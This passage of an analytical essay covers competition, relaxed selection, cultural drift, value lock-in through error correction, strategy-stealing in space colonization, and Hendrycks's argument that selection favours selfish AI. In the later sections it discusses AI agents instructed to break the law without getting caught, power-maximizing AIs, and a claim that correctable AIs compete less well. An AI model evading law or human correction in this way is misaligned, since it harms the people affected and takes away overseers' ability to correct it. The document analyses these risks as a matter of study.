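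Projectiles can carry sensors and steer towards such targets, but they are slower than light. At 90% of light speed, one launched from Andromeda would give the defender up to a quarter of a million years' warning. The defender needs only to push it off course. A sideways push of one metre per second, 10,000 years before impact, shifts it by twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun unless it can steer back. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) describes a further problem for invasion fleets. Machinery at home can launch the ships, but nothing at the destination will slow them down, so they must carry braking fuel, which the launch must also accelerate.

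Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually spend more than it could gain. He allows for exceptions when attackers hate the defender for ideological reasons, or when they surprise a civilization that is not yet prepared. Humanity is very exposed, with nearly everyone on one planet in a predictable orbit. *Colder Wars* concludes instead that deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. That view is most plausible early on, before either side has dispersed.

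In a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he is less confident than many people he talks to that defence has the advantage in space. He worries about power-maximizing agents, which want growth for its own sake and might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. A commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and inferred that letting such agents compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

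The 80% is one person's judgement about technology that nobody has built, and it could easily be wrong in either direction. The step from 80% to a 20% loss is weaker still, because easy defence protects only what somebody already holds and makes arriving first more valuable. If two civilizations set out from the same place at the same time and one is 1% faster, it reaches every distant galaxy first and can then keep it. Power-maximizing agents could win most of the universe this way without attacking anyone, though the researcher Carl Shulman has calculated that settlers who care about other things need not be much slower. The commenter separately acknowledges that a race to launch could put people who want to reflect at a disadvantage. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* raises a similar problem, since AI systems controlled by police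 forces or governments may have no mandate to settle space while a hostile system settles it.

The commenter also mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If agents can trigger it, even one with very few resources could ruin every galaxy except those already too far away for the collapse to reach.

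Good defences against outsiders may also lead to competition within a galaxy. Wiblin explains that the safest civilization would take its stars apart and scatter their hydrogen among billions of mobile habitats on random orbits, at some loss of efficiency. It would also need to find and destroy nearly every self-replicating machine that an enemy slipped into its galaxy. The habitats would be light-years apart rather than millions of light-years, close enough to trade, copy one another and perhaps fight. The habitats that multiplied fastest might then fill the galaxy, even if no outsider could conquer it.

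## Whether weak selection keeps values or lets them decay

Slack lets a competitor hold a value that doesn't help it compete, but doesn't ensure that its successors will share it. Suppose half of a large population holds a value that has no effect on fitness, and 1% of the holders' children fail to pick it up in each generation. After 100 generations, holders make up 18% of the population. If copying were perfect but holders had a 1% fitness disadvantage, they would make up 27%. Copying errors can therefore reduce a value's share of the population faster than competition does.

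Some people will also rediscover the value. If a fraction *u* of the holders' children lose it and a fraction *v* of everyone else's children adopt it, the holders' share settles at

$$\hat p = \frac{v}{u+v}$$

With *u* at 1% and *v* at 0.01%, that is about 1%. A complicated value is usually much easier to lose than to reinvent, so *v* is likely to be small. If the value gave its holders a 5% advantage, selection would keep their share near 80% despite the same losses. Values that used to be useful can therefore decline the most when competition weakens. Biologists call the weakening or removal of a pressure that used to maintain a trait "relaxed selection", and have studied its effects in many species.

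### Why cavefish lost their eyes

Eyes are useless in total darkness. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan (2023) write in *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* that hundreds and probably thousands of lineages have lost their eyes and pigment underground. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from the Mexican cavefish, because its blind cave form can still breed with the sighted form in nearby rivers.

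One explanation for why cave fish lost their eyes is that mutations accumulated. A mutation that damages an eye gene does no harm in the dark, so selection doesn't remove it. If a gene breaks once in 100,000 copies, a small cave population has a 63% chance of losing the working version entirely within 100,000 generations. The most thorough genetic estimate is that cave and river fish split 161,000 to 191,000 generations ago, which raises the chance to 80–85%. Another study dates the split to only 20,000 years ago, which would leave much less time for mutations to accumulate.

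*Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves* reports that many of the genes with drastic changes in cavefish work mainly in the developing eye. This is a sign of relaxed selection, but the fish could have gone blind for another reason and accumulated these mutations afterwards.

The rival explanation is that blind fish save energy. *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* puts the energy used for vision at 15% of resting metabolism in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. The saving probably comes from not maintaining eyes, since cavefish embryos still start to build them. Charles Breder, who studied these caves early on, doubted that the fish were short of food, though darkness makes food harder to find even where it is plentiful.

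Selection may also have favoured extra taste buds, with eye loss as a side effect. The gene *sonic hedgehog* is more active in cavefish embryos than in those of river fish. This extra activity gives a fish more taste buds, which may help it feed in the dark, but it also makes the eyes degenerate.

Cartwright, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish*, modelled caves that sighted fish keep entering from the river. A completely isolated cave population would eventually go blind through mutation alone. But if eye genes break once in a million copies, broken versions become the majority without selection only when newcomers make up less than about a millionth of each generation. Cartwright and colleagues estimate that blindness needed a selective advantage of at least 0.5%, and perhaps as much as 50%, to spread in the Mexican cavefish.

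Culver and colleagues conclude that both mutation and selection probably matter, and complain that most studies tested for only one. The distinction matters for slack. A richer food supply might have preserved eyes if they disappeared because they used too much energy, but not if they disappeared because nothing removed the broken genes.

### Unused abilities that last

Decay can be very slow when copying is accurate. In the long-running *E. coli* experiment, 12 populations have lived on glucose as their only usable food, so selection no longer maintains their ability to grow on anything else. Leiby and Marx (2014) measured how fast the bacteria grew on a range of other foods (*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*). After 20,000 generations, they grew faster than their ancestors in 165 cases and more slowly in 99; after 50,000,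 they grew faster in 119 and more slowly in 167.

The overall decline came from populations with faulty DNA repair, which can raise the mutation rate about 100-fold. By generation 50,000, these populations had improved in 39 cases and worsened in 115, while those with normal repair had improved in 80 and worsened in 52. Mutations that made proteins less stable probably caused many of the losses. In 35 of the 61 cases where bacteria with faulty repair had stopped growing on a food at their usual 37°C, they could grow on it at 30°C.

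An earlier study of the same populations had concluded that adaptation to glucose damaged the bacteria's other abilities. It measured respiration instead of growth, and Leiby and Marx found that respiration was a poor guide to growth. Judged by respiration, the bacteria had even got worse at using glucose, although their growth on it had clearly improved.

Behaviour can also persist after it stops being useful. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes Californian ground squirrels that have lived without dangerous snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years. They have lost much of their resistance to venom but still show defences against snakes and are wary of snake-like sticks. On the island of Santa Catalina in Mexico, rattlesnakes with only a remnant of a rattle still shake their tails at people.

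Rayner and colleagues suggest that such behaviours last because they burden an animal only when something triggers them, whereas it has to maintain a bodily defence all the time. They also distinguish relaxed selection from reversed selection, in which the trait has become a disadvantage and usually disappears faster. Nobody has tested across many species whether behaviours last longer than bodily traits.

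By the same reasoning, a willingness to hide refugees, which requires no sacrifice in most years, should outlast a commitment to give away a tenth of one's income. But like the silent rattle, a leftover trait can persist without serving its function. People could keep repeating a proverb about the duty to shelter strangers long after they stopped sheltering them.

### Hanson's dream time and cultural drift

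Robin Hanson thinks relaxed selection is already leading human cultures astray. In his 2009 essay "This Is the Dream Time", he described our distant ancestors as living close to subsistence in separate, slowly changing societies and mostly behaving in ways that helped them survive. He expected our distant descendants to live the same way. People in rich countries today, by contrast, can hold wildly false beliefs, or have very few children, and still live long and happy lives.

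In his 2009 essay, Hanson treated this mainly as a curiosity of our era, but in later work he treats it as a danger, which he calls cultural drift. He uses "drift" more broadly than in "random drift", to mean any change that selection doesn't keep in check, including change with a consistent direction. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a talk he gave in 2024. He began by claiming that in biology, selection among species does more to produce adaptation than selection within them, and then argued that the same is true of cultures. Most evolutionary biologists would dispute the claim about biology, because they explain adaptations mainly by selection among individuals and genes.

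The rest of Hanson's argument does not depend on that comparison. Selection among cultures requires many different cultures, some of which die out. Hanson argues that hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and that a single elite culture now dominates the world. Famine and war now rarely destroy a culture. Norms change quickly, often because activists campaign for changes that have little to do with survival. He sees falling fertility as the main symptom.

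In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds a reason to expect more copying errors. People increasingly reject specific rituals and rules in favour of abstract ideals, which suit a rapidly changing world better. A child can copy a ritual by watching it, but she has to infer an ideal such as fairness from what other people do, and she may infer something slightly different. These errors would largely cancel if everyone learned from many different examples, but not when millions of people learn from the same film or song. Hanson accepts that drift might be even worse if people had kept to specific rules, since those go out of date faster.

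He expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stall, perhaps for centuries, while insular groups with large families take over. He notes that the Amish and Mennonites double about every 20 years. At that rate, a group of 400,000 would reach ten billion in just under 300 years.

### Doubts about cultural drift

People can correct many mistakes without waiting for a culture to die. Plant breeders and vaccine developers deal with famines and epidemics that might once have destroyed a society. Governments that worry about low fertility can try to raise it, though Hanson considers most proposed remedies, such as better fertility treatment, too small to solve the problem. Scientists also need a standard for recognizing errors. It is obvious when a harvest fails, but people whose values have changed will usually judge the change by their new values.

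The evidence for Hanson's forecast is thin. Fertility has fallen, but it is only one trait, and contraception and education could have lowered it even if the world still had thousands of separate cultures. The forecast about the Amish assumes that for centuries they will keep having large families and most of their children will stay Amish. As a commenter on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* points out, liberal groups could split off from them and become the majority again. Hanson himself calls the projection naive, though he thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario. His case would be much stronger with estimates, like those biologists have for cavefish, of how fast cultures accumulate errors and how strongly selection used to remove them.

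A deeper objection is that adaptive values aren't necessarily good. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective cultural drift is a problem. If the Amish replace liberal societies, selection is working normally, and the losses Hanson fears, such as liberal values and centuries of innovation, are losses by the standards of the culture that is disappearing. In a reply, Hanson accepts that this is why people should care. He says Romans who loved their culture had reason to prevent its replacement by a Christian one, and adds that the fall of a worldwide culture would do widespread damage.

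This reply is reasonable, but it turns a theory about the health of civilization into a warning to people who like civilization as it is. They may not want to return to strong selection, which could eliminate the same values sooner.

Changes that selection doesn't constrain can also be improvements. A reader of *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had been frozen in 1500. People of that time would have been horrified to see women vote, yet few people now want to bring back slavery or the Inquisition. This shows that a change can look terrible beforehand and good afterwards, but it is weaker evidence that the change was good, because people nearly always prefer the values they grew up with.

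### No force that favours goodness

Millidge argues that slack mostly leads to decay, because most moves away from an optimum are bad. Random changes therefore tend to reduce fitness and produce strange things that nobody values. This argument is part of his case that human values came from competition.

The claim about fitness follows from the definition of an optimum, but whether the claim about value holds depends on the value. If competition used to reward loyalty and stops doing so, nothing removes the people who fail to learn it, and loyalty may decay. But if competition was eliminating an expensive love of opera, slack gives that love a better chance of surviving. Copying errors threaten both values, because most random changes to anything complicated damage it.

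A reader of the talk agreed that slack doesn't systematically produce goodness, but said that competition doesn't either. He cited what Joe Carlsmith calls "deep atheism" and concluded that no natural force does. The person who replied, apparently Millidge, mostly accepted this.

Neither weakening nor strengthening competition reliably produces good values. People who want to keep a particular value need a way to pass it on accurately, however strong the competition is.

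### Teachers, institutions and identical copies

Teaching can pass values on without selection, but not always accurately. Societies often teach the abstract principles that Millidge describes, and Hanson sees such abstraction as a source of error. Readers can disagree about what a written principle requires even when its wording has not changed.

Institutions can check new decisions against an old text, as courts do with a constitution, but the people who run them keep changing. Formation Research, which studies how bad values or regimes could become permanent, gives the example of North Korea. The regime has tried to keep its ideology intact through each succession, but each new leader has differed from the last in personality, health and competence.

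Computers can preserve information far more reliably by storing several copies. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1% chance per year of getting any particular bit (a single 0 or 1) wrong. If a computer keeps three copies and resets each bit to the majority version once a year, a bit ends up wrong only if at least two copies get it wrong in the same year, which has a probability of about 0.03%. With 15 copies, a file of a billion bits would suffer an error about once in 1,700 years, and with 21 copies, about once in 30 million years.

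An error-correcting code achieves similar protection with less storage by adding a few check bits that reveal which bit has changed. One common code protects four bits against any single error by adding three check bits, for a total of seven, whereas three full copies would take twelve.

In "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do what human minds can do. They argue that AGI would let people store complex values digitally, even those too subtle to write down as rules. Error correction would protect the values from small faults, and copies in many places would protect them from disasters such as fires. They conclude that institutions run by such systems could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action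 by intelligent beings interrupted them.

The arithmetic of error correction is sound, but error correction protects only stored information. If an agent's goals are stored in a separate file from the rest of its mind, copying that file accurately is enough to preserve them. But if its goals are mixed in with everything else it knows, learning may change them, and an error-correcting code would then preserve the changed version. One safeguard would be to restart an old copy of the agent from time to time and ask it whether its successors still pursue the original goals, though the old copy might not understand the new situation well enough to judge.

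Distance makes such checks harder. Millidge points out that a mind spread across several light-years could have only one thought every few years, so it would have to send out successors that think for themselves. He compares a successor that starts multiplying for its own benefit to a cancer cell, and expects large minds to need defences against this "mind cancer". A mind that expected its successors to diverge from its values would have little reason to send them, so their reliability would limit how far those values could spread.

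Error correction also doesn't protect an agent against selection, because even perfect copies of an agent with a competitive disadvantage lose ground to its rivals. Those rivals fall under the exception that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow for intelligent beings who can act deliberately. The argument for very long stability is therefore strongest for an institution that already dominates the world, and much weaker for one agent among many competitors.

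Accurate copying preserves bad values as well as good ones. Formation Research accepts the claim about stability but sees it as a danger, because a digital dictator would neither age nor need a successor. It suggests ways to end such a regime's control, including adding random noise to the AI system's internal settings, designing the system to wear out, and restarting it regularly. It admits that noise would probably make the system worse at everything, including useful tasks. These proposals are for roughly human-level systems, and some would fail if the system could redesign itself. Restarting could even help preserve the dictator's values, because restoring it from an old copy would undo any change of mind since that copy was made.

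## Competing as hard as anyone while keeping one's own final values

An agent whose values put it at a disadvantage may be able to remove the disadvantage without giving up the values. It could do whatever its most ruthless rival does until the contest ends, then spend its winnings on what it cares about. Because the two would behave the same way during the contest, selection would not favor the rival. A business owner who wants to found a museum could follow this strategy by reinvesting every profit until he is ready to found it.

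### The strategy-stealing assumption

The name for this idea comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts a player. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then put a mark anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if moving second. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

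In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this reasoning to the long-run future. The assumption is that whatever an AI with the wrong goals could do to gain influence over the future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is power, such as money, land or computers, that its holder can later use for any purpose. If the assumption holds, a group that starts with 30% of the world's resources should end up with about 30% of the influence.

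A standard illustration is a contest between someone who wants as much happiness as possible and a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants only to make paperclips. Both need energy, factories and defences, so they behave alike until one builds happy minds and the other builds paperclips.

Unaided humans could hardly match the work of an advanced AI. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith therefore separates labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects human workers to become uncompetitive at almost everything, but AI workers could still earn resources for humans to use as they like. He finds this picture odd, and he isn't sure that values can be separated so neatly from the ability to pursue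 them.

Getting an AI to pursue its owner's goals may take time and money that a careless rival doesn't spend. Carlsmith sets this aside and asks what disadvantages would remain if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. If an owner forbade lying, their AI still couldn't use lies to compete, even if a rival's AI did.

### Shulman's race across the universe

In 2012, Carl Shulman worked through an extreme case in which two neighbouring civilizations start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. One wants to fill it with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both send out probes that land, build more probes from local materials and launch them at new targets.

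Each probe needs an AI, star maps and a large store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start producing welfare once expansion is over might increase the data by one part in a billion. Engines, fuel and shielding weigh far more than the data store, so Shulman estimates that the instruction would slow the probe by about one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light-years, the welfare-seekers would fall 0.01 light-years behind the expansionists, a delay of about four days near the speed of light.

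If every journey took exactly as long as planned and the first to arrive kept the galaxy, the welfare-seekers would lose every galaxy at that distance with even a four-day delay. Shulman expects luck to matter far more than that delay, because probes hit debris and stars are unevenly spaced. If luck typically shifts the gap between two arrivals by a year, the expansionists reach a given galaxy first about 50.4% of the time. But this result is sensitive to his estimate of the delay. A slowdown of one part in a million would put the welfare-seekers 10,000 years behind, and arrival times would have to vary much more for luck to make up for that.

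The argument also depends on the reachable universe being finite. If it were endless, the gap between faster and slower probes would keep growing. After a trillion trillion light-years, even a slowdown of one part in a trillion would leave the slower probes a trillion light-years behind, and the faster ones would surround them. But only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before selection has much effect. Error correction could keep the instruction intact until then.

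The welfare-seekers produce little or no welfare until expansion ends. They use each new galaxy to launch more probes, and they support the frontier from the galaxies behind it as long as this gains more resources than it uses. There is nowhere further to send anything from the last galaxies they reach, so they have no reason to use up those galaxies' resources on expansion.

Hanson accepted much of this in a comment. He agreed that a civilization with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the resources nobody had burned. But he said it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else at first, and consume only in places that had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. That takes "a lot of foresight and self-control", he wrote. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much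 patience.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson's caution goes back to a model of his own. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, describes colonists who land "seeds" at oases such as stars, build up resources there and launch new seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled oases, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in their values and decide for themselves, and the process lasts long enough for the fastest to dominate the frontier. Leaving out the risk that somebody else has already taken the target, the expected number of new colonies per colony is

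$$G = \frac{R}{C \times A}$$

Here *R* is the resources available for launching seeds, *C* is the resources each seed requires, and *A* is the number of seeds that must be launched for one to arrive. If *G* is 2, the number of colonies doubles at every step. But a colony could then launch sooner or aim further, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead of the others. Its descendants would form the new frontier, and one of them could do the same. This stops only when *G* has fallen to 1, at which point colonists at the frontier have used their whole surplus to gain speed, and a colony might launch a trillion seeds for a single survivor.

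Carlsmith groups such races with arms races. Everyone involved may prefer to go slower, in which case a binding agreement would benefit them all. He thinks better technology may make such agreements easier. The strategy-stealing assumption is about whether one side loses because of what it values, which is a different problem.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) considered what happens behind the frontier. Colonists at the front have almost nothing to spare for luxuries. Selection also works against those who leave a few settlers behind, but only weakly, because this takes a tiny fraction of the resources at oases that are already out of the race. The settlers can then multiply and fill the region. Hanson assumes that they can defend it with few resources, so most of the settled universe would belong to people whose values the race had barely affected.

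This is close to Shulman's plan, and differs mainly in that Shulman's probes carry a deliberate instruction about what to do afterwards, while Hanson expects the habits of those who stay behind to be fairly arbitrary. Hanson wasn't offering a confident forecast either. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants well.

How much of the universe a race would burn depends partly on how much fuel high speeds require. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculates that if a civilization makes a fraction *f* of its matter into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, the probes travel at

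$$v = c\sqrt{1-f^2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. With *f* at 27%, they reach 96% of light speed. One solar system used this way could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star within reach. Sandberg assumes that engineers will be able to convert matter into energy perfectly, but even at far lower efficiency, the fuel would be a tiny share of what the probes could claim. His probes also make a few very long journeys, where Hanson's make many short ones, which leaves fewer generations for selection to act on.

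Another of Sandberg's results counts against strategy-stealing. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send the same probes to the same targets slightly faster and take everything. An initial 51 to 49 split of resources would become 100 to 0, even though the two sides' values made no difference to how they competed. The weaker group's best hopes are to launch in secret or to reach the speed at which dust and radiation stop anyone from going faster, so that chance decides who wins.

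The stronger group can also make mistakes. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. Its weaker rival would need 361 years to go there directly, but it gathers resources from nearby stars first and arrives after 214 years.

### The price of spending early

The same choice between spending and waiting arises in an ordinary growing economy. Two agents start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends a tenth of its returns on welfare and grows by 4.5%. If growth compounds continuously, the spender's share of their combined wealth after 200 years is

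$$\frac{e^{0.045 \times 200}}{e^{0.045 \times 200}+e^{0.05 \times 200}} = \frac{1}{1+e} \approx 27\%$$

After 400 years, the spender's share of total wealth is 12%. It still does well in absolute terms. After 200 years, it has about 8,100 times its original wealth and has spent another 900 times the original amount. But if it had waited, it would have 22,000 times its original wealth to spend, and half of the total.

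A sacrifice made only once is much less damaging. An agent that gives away a tenth of its wealth at the start and then reinvests everything has 47% of the total from then on. Christiano applied this distinction to people who care little about the distant future. They will spend their resources now, which gives AIs with longer horizons a one-time advantage but doesn't change the contest among those who remain. The researcher Wei Dai called this too glib. If people would care more about the long term on reflection, a one-time loss could still deprive them of much of what they would then want. And in a race like Sandberg's, where a small lead in resources is enough to win everything, one early sacrifice could be decisive.

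Patience on this scale doesn't come naturally to people. Robson and Samuelson's *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009) shows that if people face independent risks of death, evolution favours discounting the future at the population's growth rate plus the death rate. A child born later makes up a smaller share of a growing population, and a parent who waits may die first. With growth of 1% and mortality of 2%, a benefit loses half its weight every 23 years, and one 200 years away keeps only a quarter of a percent of its weight. Dangers that threaten everyone at once raise the discount rate further.

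Models differ on how much patience evolution should favour, and *Evolution of Impatience* (2015) mentions several arguments that it should favour perfect patience. Whatever evolution favoured in the past, most people prefer to have things sooner, so human owners may be tempted to start spending long before their AI systems would advise it.

### Which investors survive

Economists have proved a result about investors that resembles the strategy-stealing assumption. It applies to complete markets, where traders can buy contracts that pay out on any future date and under any circumstances they specify. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that if traders are equally patient and some of them have correct expectations, only traders with correct expectations survive. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, generalized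 this by showing that a trader's survival depends only on his patience and beliefs, whatever his taste for risk.

For events that repeat with fixed odds, such as coin tosses, Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two influences in a survival index:

$$\text{index} = \ln \beta - I$$

The discount factor *β* is the weight a trader gives to the next period relative to this one. *I* measures how far his beliefs are from the true odds. It is zero if his beliefs are exactly right. Anyone whose index is lower than somebody else's eventually ends up with nothing.

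Patience can make up for mistaken beliefs. Suppose a coin is fair. A trader who knows this and has a *β* of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. A trader who thinks heads comes up 60% of the time has an *I* of 0.020, but if his *β* is 0.98, his index is −0.041. Because his index is higher, in the long run he takes everything from the trader who was right about the coin.

A trader's taste for risk doesn't affect the long-run result. The proof compares how much two traders would each value a little more consumption. In the long run, patience and accuracy determine how the ratio of these two values changes. If the ratio grows without limit, one trader must value extra consumption very highly, which means he has almost nothing to consume, however cautious or bold he is.

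That last step works only if the economy's total output is limited. In an economy that grows fast enough, the ratio can also rise because the winner has more than he could want while the loser still lives comfortably. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total resources grow too quickly. The two agents growing at 5% and 4.5% could be in this position for a long time, though no economy can grow at such rates forever.

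The result also depends on complete markets, and real ones are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a contract today that pays out if a particular regime falls in 80 years. When such contracts are missing, overconfident investors can push the price of an asset so high that sensible investors save less. Blume and Easley explain that this choice is rational, yet it can eliminate the sensible investors. The result also requires that traders be free to choose how much they save. Sandroni describes an earlier model in which everyone saves by the same rule and all the wealth goes to those who maximize the expected logarithm of their returns, so attitudes to risk do matter in that model.

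These theorems support strategy-stealing within limits. A patient, well-informed investor who plans to endow an opera house can survive alongside an equally patient and well-informed one who plans to buy yachts. But in the model, everyone wants to consume something and nobody steals property. An agent that never consumes would be like a perfectly patient trader, and anyone less patient would lose ground to it.

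Keeping an open mind can also put a trader at a disadvantage. Blume and Easley found that among traders who learn by Bayes' rule and all give the truth some initial probability, the market favors those who consider a smaller range of possibilities. Traders who consider a larger range take longer to learn the truth and lose money to the others in the meantime.

### Values that a rival doesn't share

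Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. His main example is the power-maximizing agent, which wants growth for its own sake. Suppose burning a galaxy's resources lets an agent reach two more galaxies that a rival would otherwise have taken. Happiness-seekers and paperclip maximizers would both burn them. If burning them gives only a one-in-ten chance of reaching another galaxy, they would keep the galaxy they have, while an agent that cares only about getting further would burn it anyway. A treaty can't help, because that agent doesn't see the burning as a loss.

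The power-maximizer's extra resources may give it only a slight advantage in space. By Sandberg's figures, a civilization needs only a small part of its resources to get close to the speed of light, and using more adds very little speed. The advantage could be larger in a war or an arms race, where extra resources keep making a difference.

A questioner at the talk objected that some failures could harm bad agents as much as good ones. Carlsmith conceded that he could pick the rival from all possible value systems, and that the assumption would have to be extraordinarily strong to hold against every one. Real competitors may have scruples and hobbies too. The worry is more serious if competition itself tends to produce agents that have neither.

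Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap, since an agent that won't lie, cheat or steal has fewer options than one that will. The constraint reduces its growth only where the forbidden methods work, and they often fail among equals who remember who cheated. Carlsmith is wary of taking comfort from the success of liberal societies, since about a hundred years of history covers very few of the possible political systems.

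In other cases an agent could copy its rival, but doing so would defeat its own purpose. If the most productive workers were minds that suffered, a civilization that cared about welfare would have to create misery for as long as the race lasted. When someone raised this problem with Shulman, suggesting that space probes might be able to suffer, he replied that probes are mostly propulsion, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so the lives created afterwards would outweigh whatever the probes felt. That is a reasonable answer for probes, but it would not cover an economy that ran on suffering workers for centuries.

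Some agents also have people to protect. The amount of food, land and energy that ten billion humans need is roughly fixed. If providing it takes a fifth of an AI-run economy at first, it takes only 0.002% once that economy has grown 10,000-fold. The early sacrifice is much like giving up some resources once, and the agent can still compete unless the race is very close. The danger of blackmail lasts longer. However rich the protector becomes, an enemy can still pressure it by threatening to kill those people, which wouldn't work on a paperclip maximizer.

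Finally, an agent may come to want the means for their own sake. Somebody who builds up a company to pay for a museum can end up caring more about the company. Robson and Robalino describe something similar in human evolution, which left people wanting food and sex instead of offspring. Carlsmith expects competition to push in this direction, because an agent that enjoys growing needs no other reason to grow. The pressure would apply even to the descendants of Shulman's welfare-seekers. If their values varied at all, settlements that never stopped expanding would launch more probes than those that stopped on time. Shulman's plan therefore depends heavily on values being copied faithfully.

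### Whether values stay put while skills improve

Shulman treats a probe's final goal as a short instruction, kept separate from everything else the probe knows. If an AI's goals are instead mixed in with its skills, the goals have to survive a long period of training for competitive success. The moment when the AI is supposed to stop competing and start using its resources for those goals would also be unlike anything it had experienced, so a value that holds only in familiar situations might well fail then.

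Owners could guard against this by keeping the power to correct their AI, but Dai argued that a correctable AI is less competitive. An AI that defers to its user will repeat the user's mistakes, and it can't use a strategy too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano replied that users needn't choose the strategy. They can tell the AI to acquire flexible influence and leave that influence under their control, rather than telling it to start a car company, and the AI can judge which resources are worth having as well as any rival could. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to assume narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI would be safe, and much broader ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said he had always meant what users would want on reflection, and he doubted that the ambiguity hid an important problem.

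Even if Christiano is right, someone has to check that the AI still wants what it is supposed to want. Carlsmith points out that a competitor that doesn't care what its successors value can skip that work.

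## Whether selection already acts on AI systems

A developer who skips checks on an AI system's values can release it sooner. If customers prefer that system, other developers will copy it and its unexamined values. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety expects this kind of competition to produce selfish AI systems. His paper started a debate about whether AI systems already evolve by natural selection, and researchers have since begun to test the idea in simulated markets.

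### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the three conditions for selection. They vary, because users adapt them to different jobs. New systems resemble old ones, because developers modify earlier models or, when training from scratch, reuse earlier designs and data. Some systems also spread further than others, because more people buy or imitate them.

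He uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system's intentions. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs has more cubs of its own, even though it has no concept of fitness. An AI system that takes over somebody's job is often selfish in the same sense.

In Hendrycks's central example, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally do better, and rivals then copy it. Hendrycks concludes that careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because less careful ones will build the systems that spread.

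How fast this happens depends on how often the extra options matter. Suppose undetected lawbreaking would raise profits by 20% in one job out of 200. The law-abiding agent then has a disadvantage of 0.1%, and its share of a large population falls from half to 1% in about 4,600 generations. Hendrycks thinks several AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes, in which case 4,600 generations would take days. But faster copying speeds up selection only if a person or program uses the agents' results to choose which ones to copy, and does so just as often. Hendrycks (2024) says in his lecture slides that the degree of danger depends on how much competition and variation there is, and he expects a lot of both.

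### The comparison with dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the three conditions, but deny that this makes them selfish. Dogs meet the conditions too, but for thousands of years people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and most dogs are now docile. Boudry and Friederich argue that people domesticate AI systems in a similar way, by deciding which ones to develop, copy and discard.

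They also think competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the legal settlements over the airline's security failures contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades as safety standards rose.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from aircraft and reactors. People can use it for almost anything, so regulators can't list every way it might fail, and engineers don't fully understand how it works inside. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred crops for millennia without understanding genetics, but this example isn't entirely reassuring, because some bred potatoes turned out to be poisonous. They also stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could breed AI systems to kill.

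Selection alone doesn't predict selfishness. Which systems spread depends on what developers and customers want and what they can check. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread because it only appears useful, like coffee grown with a hidden pesticide.

In domestication, too, the slack belongs to the breeder rather than the animal, since breeders don't breed sheepdogs that ignore sheep. The same is true of a developer and its AI system. A developer with high profits can keep an AI system honest even where honesty loses sales, but one close to bankruptcy may not be able to.

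### Breeders and ecosystems

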